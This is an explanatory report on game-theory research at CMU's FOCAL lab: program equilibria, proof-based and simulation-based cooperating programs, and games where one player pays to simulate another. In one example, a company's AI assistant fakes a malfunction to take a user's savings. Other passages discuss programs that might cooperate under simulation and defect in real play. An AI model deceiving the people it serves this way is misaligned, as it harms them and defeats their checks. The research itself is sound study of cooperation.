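# Program equilibrium and simulation between players: the work of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL)

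## What can players achieve once they can read or run each other's code?

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University studies how games change when the players are computer programs that others can read, copy and run before anyone acts. In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, directs the lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, gave it $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, and the foundation's *Announcements* list a further $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

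Game theorists developed their tools with people, firms and states in mind. Such players can guess at one another's plans but cannot inspect them. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that AI agents differ because one can run several copies of an agent, erase its memory, read its source code, or put it in a simulation that it cannot tell from reality. FOCAL hopes that some of these differences allow cooperation where ordinary players would fail to cooperate.

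### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of players failing to cooperate even though both would gain from it. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

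Defecting pays more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Yet a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player better off. (Many game theorists also count a change that helps one player and harms nobody, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the term that way. In the prisoner's dilemma both players gain, so the stricter sense applies.)

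Defecting is still the best choice when players use mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with probabilities fixed beforehand. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is always more. The formula for defecting also gives the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. An opponent trying to minimise the player's payoff sets *q* to 0, and the player's best reply is to defect, so the minimax payoff is 1.

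Players with nearly identical goals can fall into the same trap. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that provide a service together, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels. Each agent earns that lower level, plus a bonus of 4 if it undercuts the other or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 both earn 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. The other then does best to drop to 5, and the undercutting stops only when both choose 0 and earn 2. Adding more quality levels while keeping the same bonus brings the agents' interests arbitrarily close to those of the people they serve, but the only equilibrium is still the worst possible service. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent separately does not ensure that the system of agents behaves well.

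The usual explanation for cooperation in games like these is that people meet again, but this requires the end to be uncertain. If both players know that round ten is the last, both will defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another, and that both players use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *δ*), so each player expects a total of 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating yields at least as much whenever *δ* is 1/2 or more. At *δ* = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14.

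The folk theorem for repeated games (strictly a family of theorems with slightly different conditions) extends this reasoning to other games and outcomes. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of the players' actions can produce it. If another round is likely enough, the players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. Conitzer and Oesterheld see a difficulty in this, since players must settle on one of the many equilibria. They also object that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

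### Choosing a program instead of an action

Access to code can support cooperation in a game played only once, as repetition can in a game played many times. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar. If neither cares about the other's streets, the funds face a prisoner's dilemma. They both clean streets and get 30,000 units each, although they would each get 40,000 if both paid for climate work. AI systems could instead manage the two funds, and both funds could publish the code, perhaps because their donors insist on it.

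In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action. The actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. With two programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1 gets *u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)), where *p*₁(*p*₂) is the action that *p*₁ outputs after reading *p*₂. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs where no player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. The players are the people or organisations that submit the programs. The programs don't need to compare options and can be three lines long.

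Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but McAfee and Howard had described the setting in the 1980s, and Rubinstein had in 1998. For the prisoner's dilemma, all four came up with much the same program, which later authors nicknamed CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot meets defection and gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players play only once and have no reputation at stake. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

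Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Players can reach a set of payoffs in program equilibrium exactly when they could achieve it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The proof uses an extended CliqueBot whose text lists the agreed strategy for every player and, for each player who might deviate, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to their minimax payoff. The program plays its agreed strategy if all the other players' texts match its own, and if one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

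The agreement need not be fair. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, FOCAL's assistant director Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player still has reason to accept, because any other program would bring it at most 1. The second player could cooperate as little as one time in three, at which point the first would average 1 and lose nothing by switching programs.

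This cooperation depends on the programs' texts being identical. If one player's CliqueBot contains an extra space, each program finds a difference and defects, and both players get 1 even though both set out to cooperate by the same rule. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that a changed comment has the same effect. So does writing one version in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but the two charitable funds probably could not, since each fund's AI may need code for its own causes. Simply loosening the comparison is not safe either. On AXRP, Oesterheld described an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

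### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A player would like its choice to depend on how the other program acts, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other, so both searches might be expected to fail. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

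The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove the conditional "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". Given a proof of *P*, each FairBot would have its proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate, which makes *P* true. The system can prove this conditional from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. The argument works even if the two programs have different texts or are written in different programming languages. The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do, but Critch showed that versions limited to proofs of a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised games between such limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks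 every step of a proof.

The logic is sound, but it is hard to see how to use it with the AI systems that people actually build. Searching all proofs up to a useful length takes an enormous amount of computation. Worse, the opponent has to be a program one can prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, a proof about its output may be difficult or impossible to find. The network's behaviour comes from numerical weights, and its code contains no explicit rule for when to cooperate. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, suggested treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other agent, and Oesterheld agreed. It is an open question whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

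### Simulating the opponent

A player can run a neural network without being able to prove anything about it. The obvious way to use simulation is to write a program that runs the opponent's program, gives it the simulating program's own code to read, and copies its action. If only one player can simulate the other, one simulation is enough. If both players use this program, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts.

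Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses randomness to end the chain of simulations. His grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. If two of these programs meet and *ε* = 0.01, each program in the chain has a 1% chance of acting without a simulation, so the chain is certain to end, after (1 − *ε*)/*ε* = 99 simulations on average. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies that result, so both players cooperate and get 3. Oesterheld likens the rule to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without a simulation corresponds to the opening move, and the simulation's result corresponds to the opponent's previous move.

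To see when this is an equilibrium, let one player submit grounded FairBot and the other submit any program at all. All that matters about the second program is the probability *q* with which it cooperates after reading FairBot's code. It reads the same code in the simulation as in reality, so it has no way to behave well in the test and badly afterwards. FairBot cooperates with probability

*c* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*.

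The deviator's real choice and FairBot's choice are independent random draws, so the deviator expects

3*qc* + 5(1 − *q*)*c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*),

where the missing fourth term is the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual FairBot pays 3. Substituting for *c* and subtracting from 3 gives the deviator's loss:

(1 − *q*) × [2 − 4*ε* − (1 − *ε*)*q*].

The first factor is never negative. The bracket shrinks as *q* grows and reaches 1 − 3*ε* at *q* = 1, so a player can't gain by deviating if *ε* is at most 1/3. If *ε* is larger, the bracket is negative for some *q* just below 1, and the deviator gains.

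With *ε* = 0.1, a program that always defects against FairBot earns 1.4, and one that cooperates half the time earns 2.425. With *ε* = 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6, still less than the 3 from always cooperating, but a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. Occasional defection therefore sets the limit on *ε* at 1/3, since constant defection would not beat cooperation until *ε* passed 1/2. The limit also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3.

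The best evidence that these programs are less brittle than CliqueBot is probably a proof in the same note. Oesterheld shows that a grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. The grounded FairBot's code implies that it will cooperate if the proof-based program does, and it then follows from Löb's theorem that both cooperate. Two players who never spoke and who chose quite different methods could therefore still get 3 each. However, "robust" remains an informal word in this literature. Oesterheld told AXRP that a game theorist at a conference had found it strange that nobody had defined it as a property of equilibria.

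Grounded FairBot has its own drawbacks. It cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it would get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a proof-based program, PrudentBot, to avoid this. Against a program that always defects, Grounded FairBot gets 1 − *ε* and the defector gets 1 + 4*ε*. A smaller *ε* reduces that loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, so the average running time grows roughly as 1/*ε*. Oesterheld thinks a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work. Adding a third player causes a more serious problem. Each program then has two others to simulate, so the chain becomes a branching tree that may never end if *ε* is small.

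## When does it help if one player can pay to simulate the other?

If only one player can simulate the other, the players cannot get caught in an endless chain of simulations. But she may not find simulation worthwhile, since running someone else's program takes money, computing time or expert labour. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) starts from an ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action. She pays a cost *c*, learns exactly which action the simulated player will take, and makes her best reply to it. This is called pure-strategy simulation, and it reveals the action even if the simulated player chooses it at random. The model assumes that the simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or cannot react to it.

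### Alice and Bobble

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If Bobble instructs the AI to cooperate, the AI makes a profit of $50,000, and Alice and Bobble get $25,000 each. Bobble could instead defect by having the AI fake a malfunction, and take the whole $150,000. Alice gains on average from trusting Bobble only if the chance that it defects is below one in five. But if she trusted it, Bobble would earn more by defecting, so she declines the offer and neither gains anything.

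Bobble now shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox. Once she has simulated, she trusts Bobble if the AI is going to cooperate and walks out if it isn't. Simulation therefore adds one row to the table, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

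In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. It is not an equilibrium for Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, and if she always did that, Bobble would defect.

If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice expects 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* from trusting blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 from simulating. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating whether Alice trusts or simulates, but defecting gets it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. It is indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. On average, she earns 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble earns 25, which is $16,250 and $25,000 more than if she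 walked out, even though Bobble still takes her savings about 1.2% of the time (0.07 × 1/6).

The old equilibrium also remains. If Bobble cooperates less than 28% of the time, Alice expects to gain less than 7 from simulating it, so she walks out without doing so. Bobble then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Simulation adds a better equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

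### How the cost matters

Like Alice, any player who simulates only some of the time must be indifferent between simulating and not simulating, so the value of the information equals its cost. That value is what she could earn by knowing the other player's action in advance, minus what she could earn by making her best reply to the probabilities alone. If it were lower than the cost, she would never simulate, and if it were higher, she would always simulate. Against Bobble the value is 100*d*, the expected loss that Alice avoids, so a cost of 7 again gives *d* = 7%.

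Making simulation cheaper therefore doesn't always lead to more of it. Bobble defects 19% of the time at a cost of 19 and 1% of the time at a cost of 1. Alice simulates five times in six at either cost, because her simulation rate must keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the cost isn't part of Bobble's payoffs. A lower cost does raise her earnings, which are 25 − 1.25*c*, or 1.25 at a cost of 19 and 23.75 at a cost of 1. Above a cost of 20, she would do better to walk out, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

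Kovařík and colleagues prove that every game follows this pattern, with a finite number of breakpoints, or costs at which the kind of equilibrium can change, as it does at 20 for Alice. Between two breakpoints, each equilibrium extends into a family in which the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost. The number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of actions. If the cost is negative, meaning that someone pays the simulator to simulate, she always does it. The simulated player then effectively moves first, in full view of the simulator.

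A low simulation cost also makes many games easier to solve. Suppose the payoffs are generic, meaning they look like independent random draws with no exact ties. If the cost is positive but below the first breakpoint, each player mixes at most two actions in equilibrium. The simulator mixes simulation with one ordinary action, and the simulated player mixes a usual action with one deviation, as Alice and Bobble do. A computer can find all such equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. If payoffs can tie, simulation games can be as hard to solve as any other games.

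It is harder to tell whether simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues ask whether it adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. Deciding this for arbitrary games is co-NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The proof constructs games in which simulation guarantees the simulator a payoff of *x*, so it helps only if no original equilibrium gave her more than *x*. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had shown in 2008 that looking for an equilibrium that gives a player more than a set amount is NP-hard. The 2023 paper's discussion describes the check as needing little computation when payoffs are generic. That seems hasty, since the check also requires the equilibria of the original game, and the fast method finds only those of the game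 with simulation.

### Games in which only trust is missing

No simple test covers all games, so Kovařík and colleagues look for classes of games in which the effect of simulation is predictable. Suppose the simulated player could publicly commit to one action before the simulator replied, and chose the best commitment for itself. A game is a generalised trust game if every outcome that could result is a Pareto improvement over every equilibrium of the original game. Alice's game qualifies because Bobble would commit to cooperating, Alice would trust it, and both would earn 25 instead of 0.

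The main positive theorem is that in any generalised trust game, a sufficiently low cost of simulation creates an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, the simulated player gets the same payoff from each. The proof generalises the calculation for Alice and Bobble. The simulated player mostly takes the action it would have committed to, and deviates with a probability proportional to the cost. As the cost approaches zero, so does the probability of deviating, and the payoffs approach those of the commitment.

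The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class, and one-sided simulation doesn't help there. A simulator who always makes her best reply will defect whatever she learns, so she never pays to simulate. Grounded FairBot can achieve cooperation in this game because it answers cooperation with cooperation, even though defecting would be its best reply. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator doesn't behave this way. They acknowledge that this assumption limits their results and think it is worth relaxing.

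### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can hurt the simulated player but never help them. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays 1. Without simulation, the simulator loses 0.8 on average. If she can pay 0.5 to simulate the other player, she always does so and always matches. She then gains 0.5 after the cost of simulating, and the other player loses 1.

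It is more surprising that the option can hurt the simulator, who is free to ignore it. This happens in the commitment game, where the simulator chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so without simulation they play Down and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player is going to simulate, however, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will reply with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. With free simulation this is a second equilibrium, in which the row player earns half as much. A small positive cost changes little. At *c* = 0.1 there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and earns 0.95. The original equilibrium still exists, but the row player would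 be safer if both players knew that she couldn't simulate, because it would then be the only one.

Simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The player who can be simulated then protects their share with a random four-letter password. The simulator gets 200 if she guesses it, leaving the other player with −10, but a wrong guess sends her to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If simulation costs less than 100, she gains by using it to learn the password and take the money. The other player foresees this and refuses to start the business.

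The good equilibrium disappears here, although the bad one survived in Alice's game. An equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when simulating costs at least as much as the information would be worth in that equilibrium. If both players choose definite actions, simulating reveals nothing new, so the equilibrium survives even if simulating is free. An equilibrium that relies on a secret random choice survives only if simulating is expensive.

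Both players sometimes do best when simulation has a moderate cost. In another of the 2023 examples, Bob chooses between a joint project with a password and a guessing game that he almost always wins unless Alice simulates him. Knowing his choice is worth about 300 to Alice if he picks the guessing game and 100 if he picks the project. When simulation costs 101, she simulates a quarter of the time, mainly to protect herself against the guessing game, and Bob nearly always picks the project. Alice earns about 99 and Bob about 75. If simulation is free or too expensive, one of them walks away and both get nothing.

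### When the simulator learns only the probabilities

A program can draw its random numbers from a physical device whose output a simulation of the program cannot predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) therefore study mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the probabilities of the simulated player's actions. In their setting, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse the robot but cannot analyse Bob. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, she learns only those probabilities. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots that each make one fixed move, she learns which move the chosen robot will make.

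The difference is enough to destroy cooperation in a simple trust game. If Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, each player now gets 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she walks out, both get 0. Analysing the robot costs her 2. If Alice could learn the robot's exact action, the earlier reasoning would apply: the robot would defect 2% of the time, Alice would simulate it 80% of the time, and on average she would earn 17.6 and Bob 20.

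Suppose she learns only the probabilities and Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk. He can continue in this way as long as trusting is worth at least as much to her as walking out. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, trusting it is worth

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100,

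which reaches zero at *p* = 100/120, or about 83.3%. Alice would need 102/120 = 85% to recover her cost of 2, but once she has paid, the money is gone and only the remaining choice matters. Against the 83.3% robot Bob earns 33.3 whenever she trusts it, compared with 20 from a robot that always cooperates.

Alice therefore never gains from simulating. She finds either a robot that leaves her with zero or one she should walk away from, and in both cases she is down by 2. So she doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to send anything but a robot that defects, and Alice walks away.

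In the same paper, Kovařík and colleagues extend this to a general theorem. Suppose the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, and never responds in a way that leaves both players worse off than another response would. Then mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than the original ones. The simulated player can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one it wants, and respond to that one by giving the simulator only what she could guarantee herself anyway, which leaves her nothing extra to pay for a simulation. The simple trust game fits the theorem because Bob's choice matters only if Alice trusts him, so it makes no difference whether he sees her move first.

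For arbitrary games, it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium better than every equilibrium of the original game. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, better for either one of them, a higher total payoff, or a higher payoff for whoever is worse off.

### Partial trust

Alice can escape the trap if she has a reasonable alternative to full trust. Suppose she can secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. Cooperation then yields 10 each, and defection costs her 25 and gives Bob 25. The robot cannot tell which kind of trust it has received. The columns show Alice's choices, and her payoff again comes first:

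| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Against a robot that defects with probability *d*, full trust is worth 20 − 120*d* to Alice and partial trust 10 − 35*d*. Full trust is at least as good as long as *d* is at most 10/85, so Bob can lower the cooperation rate only to 75/85, about 88.2%, before she switches to partial trust. (The paper's introduction misprints the formula for this threshold, but its appendix has the correct ratio.) At that rate, both kinds of trust are worth about 5.88 to her, so she now gains from dealing with Bob, and that gain can cover the cost of a simulation.

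In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot and sometimes one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes partially trusts without simulating. When she simulates, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks out if she sees the defector. Before the simulation cost of 2, both choices earn her the same against the 88.2% robot, while simulating saves her 25 against the defector. She is therefore indifferent when the defector appears with probability 2/25 = 8%, and she earns 0.92 × 5.88 − 2, or about 3.4.

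The 88.2% robot earns Bob about 29.4 under full trust and 11.8 under partial trust, while the defector earns 0 if Alice simulates and 25 if she doesn't. If she simulates with probability *s*, he is indifferent when

29.4*s* + 11.8(1 − *s*) = 25(1 − *s*),

which gives *s* = 9/29, about 31%. Bob then earns 25 × 20/29, or about 17.2.

Neither player can do better by switching. Alice would lose about 2.6 if she trusted fully without simulating, and she would earn nothing if she walked out. Bob's best alternative robot defects two times in seven, which is just low enough for Alice to still partly trust it after simulating, and it would earn him 14.3. Both players gain from simulation, since without it both would get 0. The equilibrium holds as long as simulating costs less than about 4.8, at which point Alice's profit falls to zero.

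Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games with several levels of trust. It requires some partial level to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does, as 10 to 25 is better than 20 to 100. The simulated player must also earn enough from cooperating under full trust, or it would settle for a lower level of trust and defect more often. Finally, the robot must be unable to tell partial trust from full trust. Otherwise it could always defect against partial trust, which would leave Alice with only full trust or walking out, and the negative theorem would apply again.

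Mixed-strategy simulation also helps when players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In one example, Alice and Bob must pick the same one of two projects, each of which leads to a trust game, and both opt out and earn 1 without simulation. If Alice can simulate Bob, he usually sends a robot for her preferred project and occasionally one for his own. Even if the robot leaves Alice no better off than walking out would, she has a reason to pay to simulate it, because she learns which project to choose. When simulation costs 1, there is an equilibrium in which Alice and Bob earn about 8.9 and 21.7 respectively. The general theorem requires that the players prefer different projects and that Bob does badly enough when Alice walks out of one.

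The last case where simulation helps involves privacy, and here it is better for Alice to learn less. If Bob's robot generates the password at random, Alice learns from mixed-strategy simulation only that every password is equally likely, so Bob's money is safe. Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game and let Bob refuse to play. He then refuses if Alice can use pure-strategy simulation, but mixed-strategy simulation still makes both players better off.

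## Which agreements can programs sustain by simulating each other?

Grounded FairBot acts without running a simulation with a small probability *ε*. When all the players can simulate each other, this is enough to end the chain of simulations between two players, but not among three. With three players, the first program starts 2(1 − *ε*) simulations on average, those start another 4(1 − *ε*)², and the number keeps growing with each round if *ε* is below 1/2.

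Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a process is to end. Let *h* be the probability that a program halts. Either it acts at once or both of its simulations have to halt, so

*h* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *ε*/(1 − *ε*). The probability of halting within a given number of levels rises with that number but never exceeds the smaller solution. At *ε* = 0.1, the programs have only an 11% chance of ever halting. Setting *ε* to 1/2 would raise that chance to 100%, but each program would then ignore the others half the time.

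A program could instead pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. This is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. If every program copies the opponent it simulated, cooperation is an equilibrium for any *ε* up to 1/3. The programs punish defection with more defection, which hurts everyone, so they don't have to identify who defected first.

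In other games, a player does need to know who defected first. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 is a referee who can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A player gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if the other retaliates and another 3 if the referee fines them, so defection is unprofitable only if both happen. Suppose the referee's program simulates only player 2 and finds a defection. It can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is retaliating against player 3, and in the second case a fine on player 2 would reward player 3 for defecting first.

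### Giving each simulation a time step

Cooper and colleagues' solution is for each program to settle first how deep its simulations will go, and then to give the simulated programs random numbers that make them stop in time. In the first version, all the programs have shared randomness, meaning that they read the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

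1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below *ε*. This count, *T*, is its time step.
2. If *T* is 0, it acts at once, using the opening move of its policy (its strategy for a repeated game).
3. Otherwise it runs all the submitted programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. Removing the first *T* numbers puts the programs at step 0, removing one fewer puts them at step 1, and so on up to step *T* − 1.
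4. It arranges the resulting actions in order, as if they were the history of a repeated game, and its policy chooses an action in reply.

Let *ε* be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the real programs are at step 2. Removing the first two numbers leaves a sequence that starts at 0.04, and programs that receive it act immediately. Their actions form round one. Removing only the first number leaves a sequence that starts 0.35, 0.04. Programs that receive it are at step 1, so they simulate round one and reply to it. Their replies form round two, and the real programs reply to both rounds.

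The process halts because every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it, and programs at step 0 run no simulations. It halts even if the players choose different values of *ε*, since one can count the steps using the smallest value.

A simulated program can't tell that it is in a simulation, because removing numbers from the front of a random sequence leaves another random sequence. A program at step 2 can see two earlier rounds, but nothing in its input shows whether there are later ones. It therefore can't cooperate in simulations and defect only in the real game, just as players in a repeated game can't wait until the last round to defect if they don't know which round that is.

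The algorithm is very slow if programs repeat simulations they have already run. With three players, a program at step *T* then sets off 4*ᵀ* − 1 simulations, or 262,143 at step 9, which is the average step when *ε* = 0.1. For any *ε* below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to halt. But only 27 of the simulations at step 9 are different, three for each earlier step, so a program can avoid the repetition by storing each result. The expected running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/*ε*, as long as the policies are quick to compute.

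### Agreements with shared randomness

With shared randomness, the programs are in effect playing a repeated game that ends with probability *ε* after each round, where only the last round is real and the earlier ones are simulated. Each player's expected payoff is *ε* times their expected total payoff in the repeated game. This holds even if one player submits a very different program, provided that everything still halts, so an equilibrium of the repeated game is also an equilibrium of the program game.

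If *ε* is small enough, programs of this kind can therefore sustain all the payoffs that the folk theorem for repeated games allows, including those that the players can reach only by coordinating through the shared random numbers. In the proof, the policies follow an agreed sequence of actions and, if a player deviates, hold that player to their minimax payoff from then on.

One of Cooper and colleagues' examples has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also defect and run off with 14, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. If all three defect, only the first two in numerical order get away with any gold. Pirate 1's payoffs from cooperating and defecting are:

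| | Others cooperate | One hires a lawyer, one cooperates | Both hire lawyers | At least one defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate 1 cooperates** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Pirate 1 defects** | 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 |

Suppose each policy cooperates until someone fails to, then hires a lawyer in every later round. A pirate whose program first defects at some step gains 4 if that step is the real one and loses 1 if the real one comes later. The second case is (1 − *ε*)/*ε* times as likely as the first. At *ε* = 0.1, she loses 1 nine times as often as she gains 4, and defecting doesn't raise her expected payoff for any *ε* up to 1/5.

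The theorem needs an awkward rule against programs reading their private random numbers. Nobody can predict an action that depends on these numbers, and no general method can determine whether a program's output depends on them. Cooper and colleagues' program therefore checks only whether a simulated program reads its private numbers. If so, it records a special symbol in place of the action, and the policies in the proof punish this like any other deviation. On AXRP, Oesterheld defended the rule with the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources at random, so the others can't guard against the theft. He accepted that it may be too strict where private randomness does no harm. The rule also means a player must choose a password with the shared random numbers. Everyone can then work out the password, and only the threat of punishment stops them from using it.

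The players also have to agree on *ε* and on the source of the random numbers, which Oesterheld described as a drawback that the two-player program avoids. If their values of *ε* differ, the programs still halt, but they no longer play a single repeated game and the theorem doesn't apply. The players could make their own shared randomness by each putting a random string of bits in their program and having the programs combine the strings. No player could then bias the result if the others chose their strings at random. But a finite string allows only finitely many time steps, and a program that could recognise the last step could safely defect there. Cooper and colleagues expect the gain from defecting to vanish as the strings get longer, but they leave the details to future work.

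*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used a shared signal to make simulations of several opponents stop together. A randomising device tracks how deeply nested each simulation is and gives all programs at the same depth the same signal to stop or continue. A program that doesn't stop simulates all its opponents once, then either keeps to the agreement or punishes the deviator. A single round of simulation is enough because these programs have access to each other's exact probabilities, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs get only sampled actions and need a longer history.

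DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their programs for a different problem, private information. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. A program can be written to disclose such a secret only to programs that will keep to the agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting too, although with actual programs a player may gain a small amount by deviating.

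### Three pirates without shared randomness

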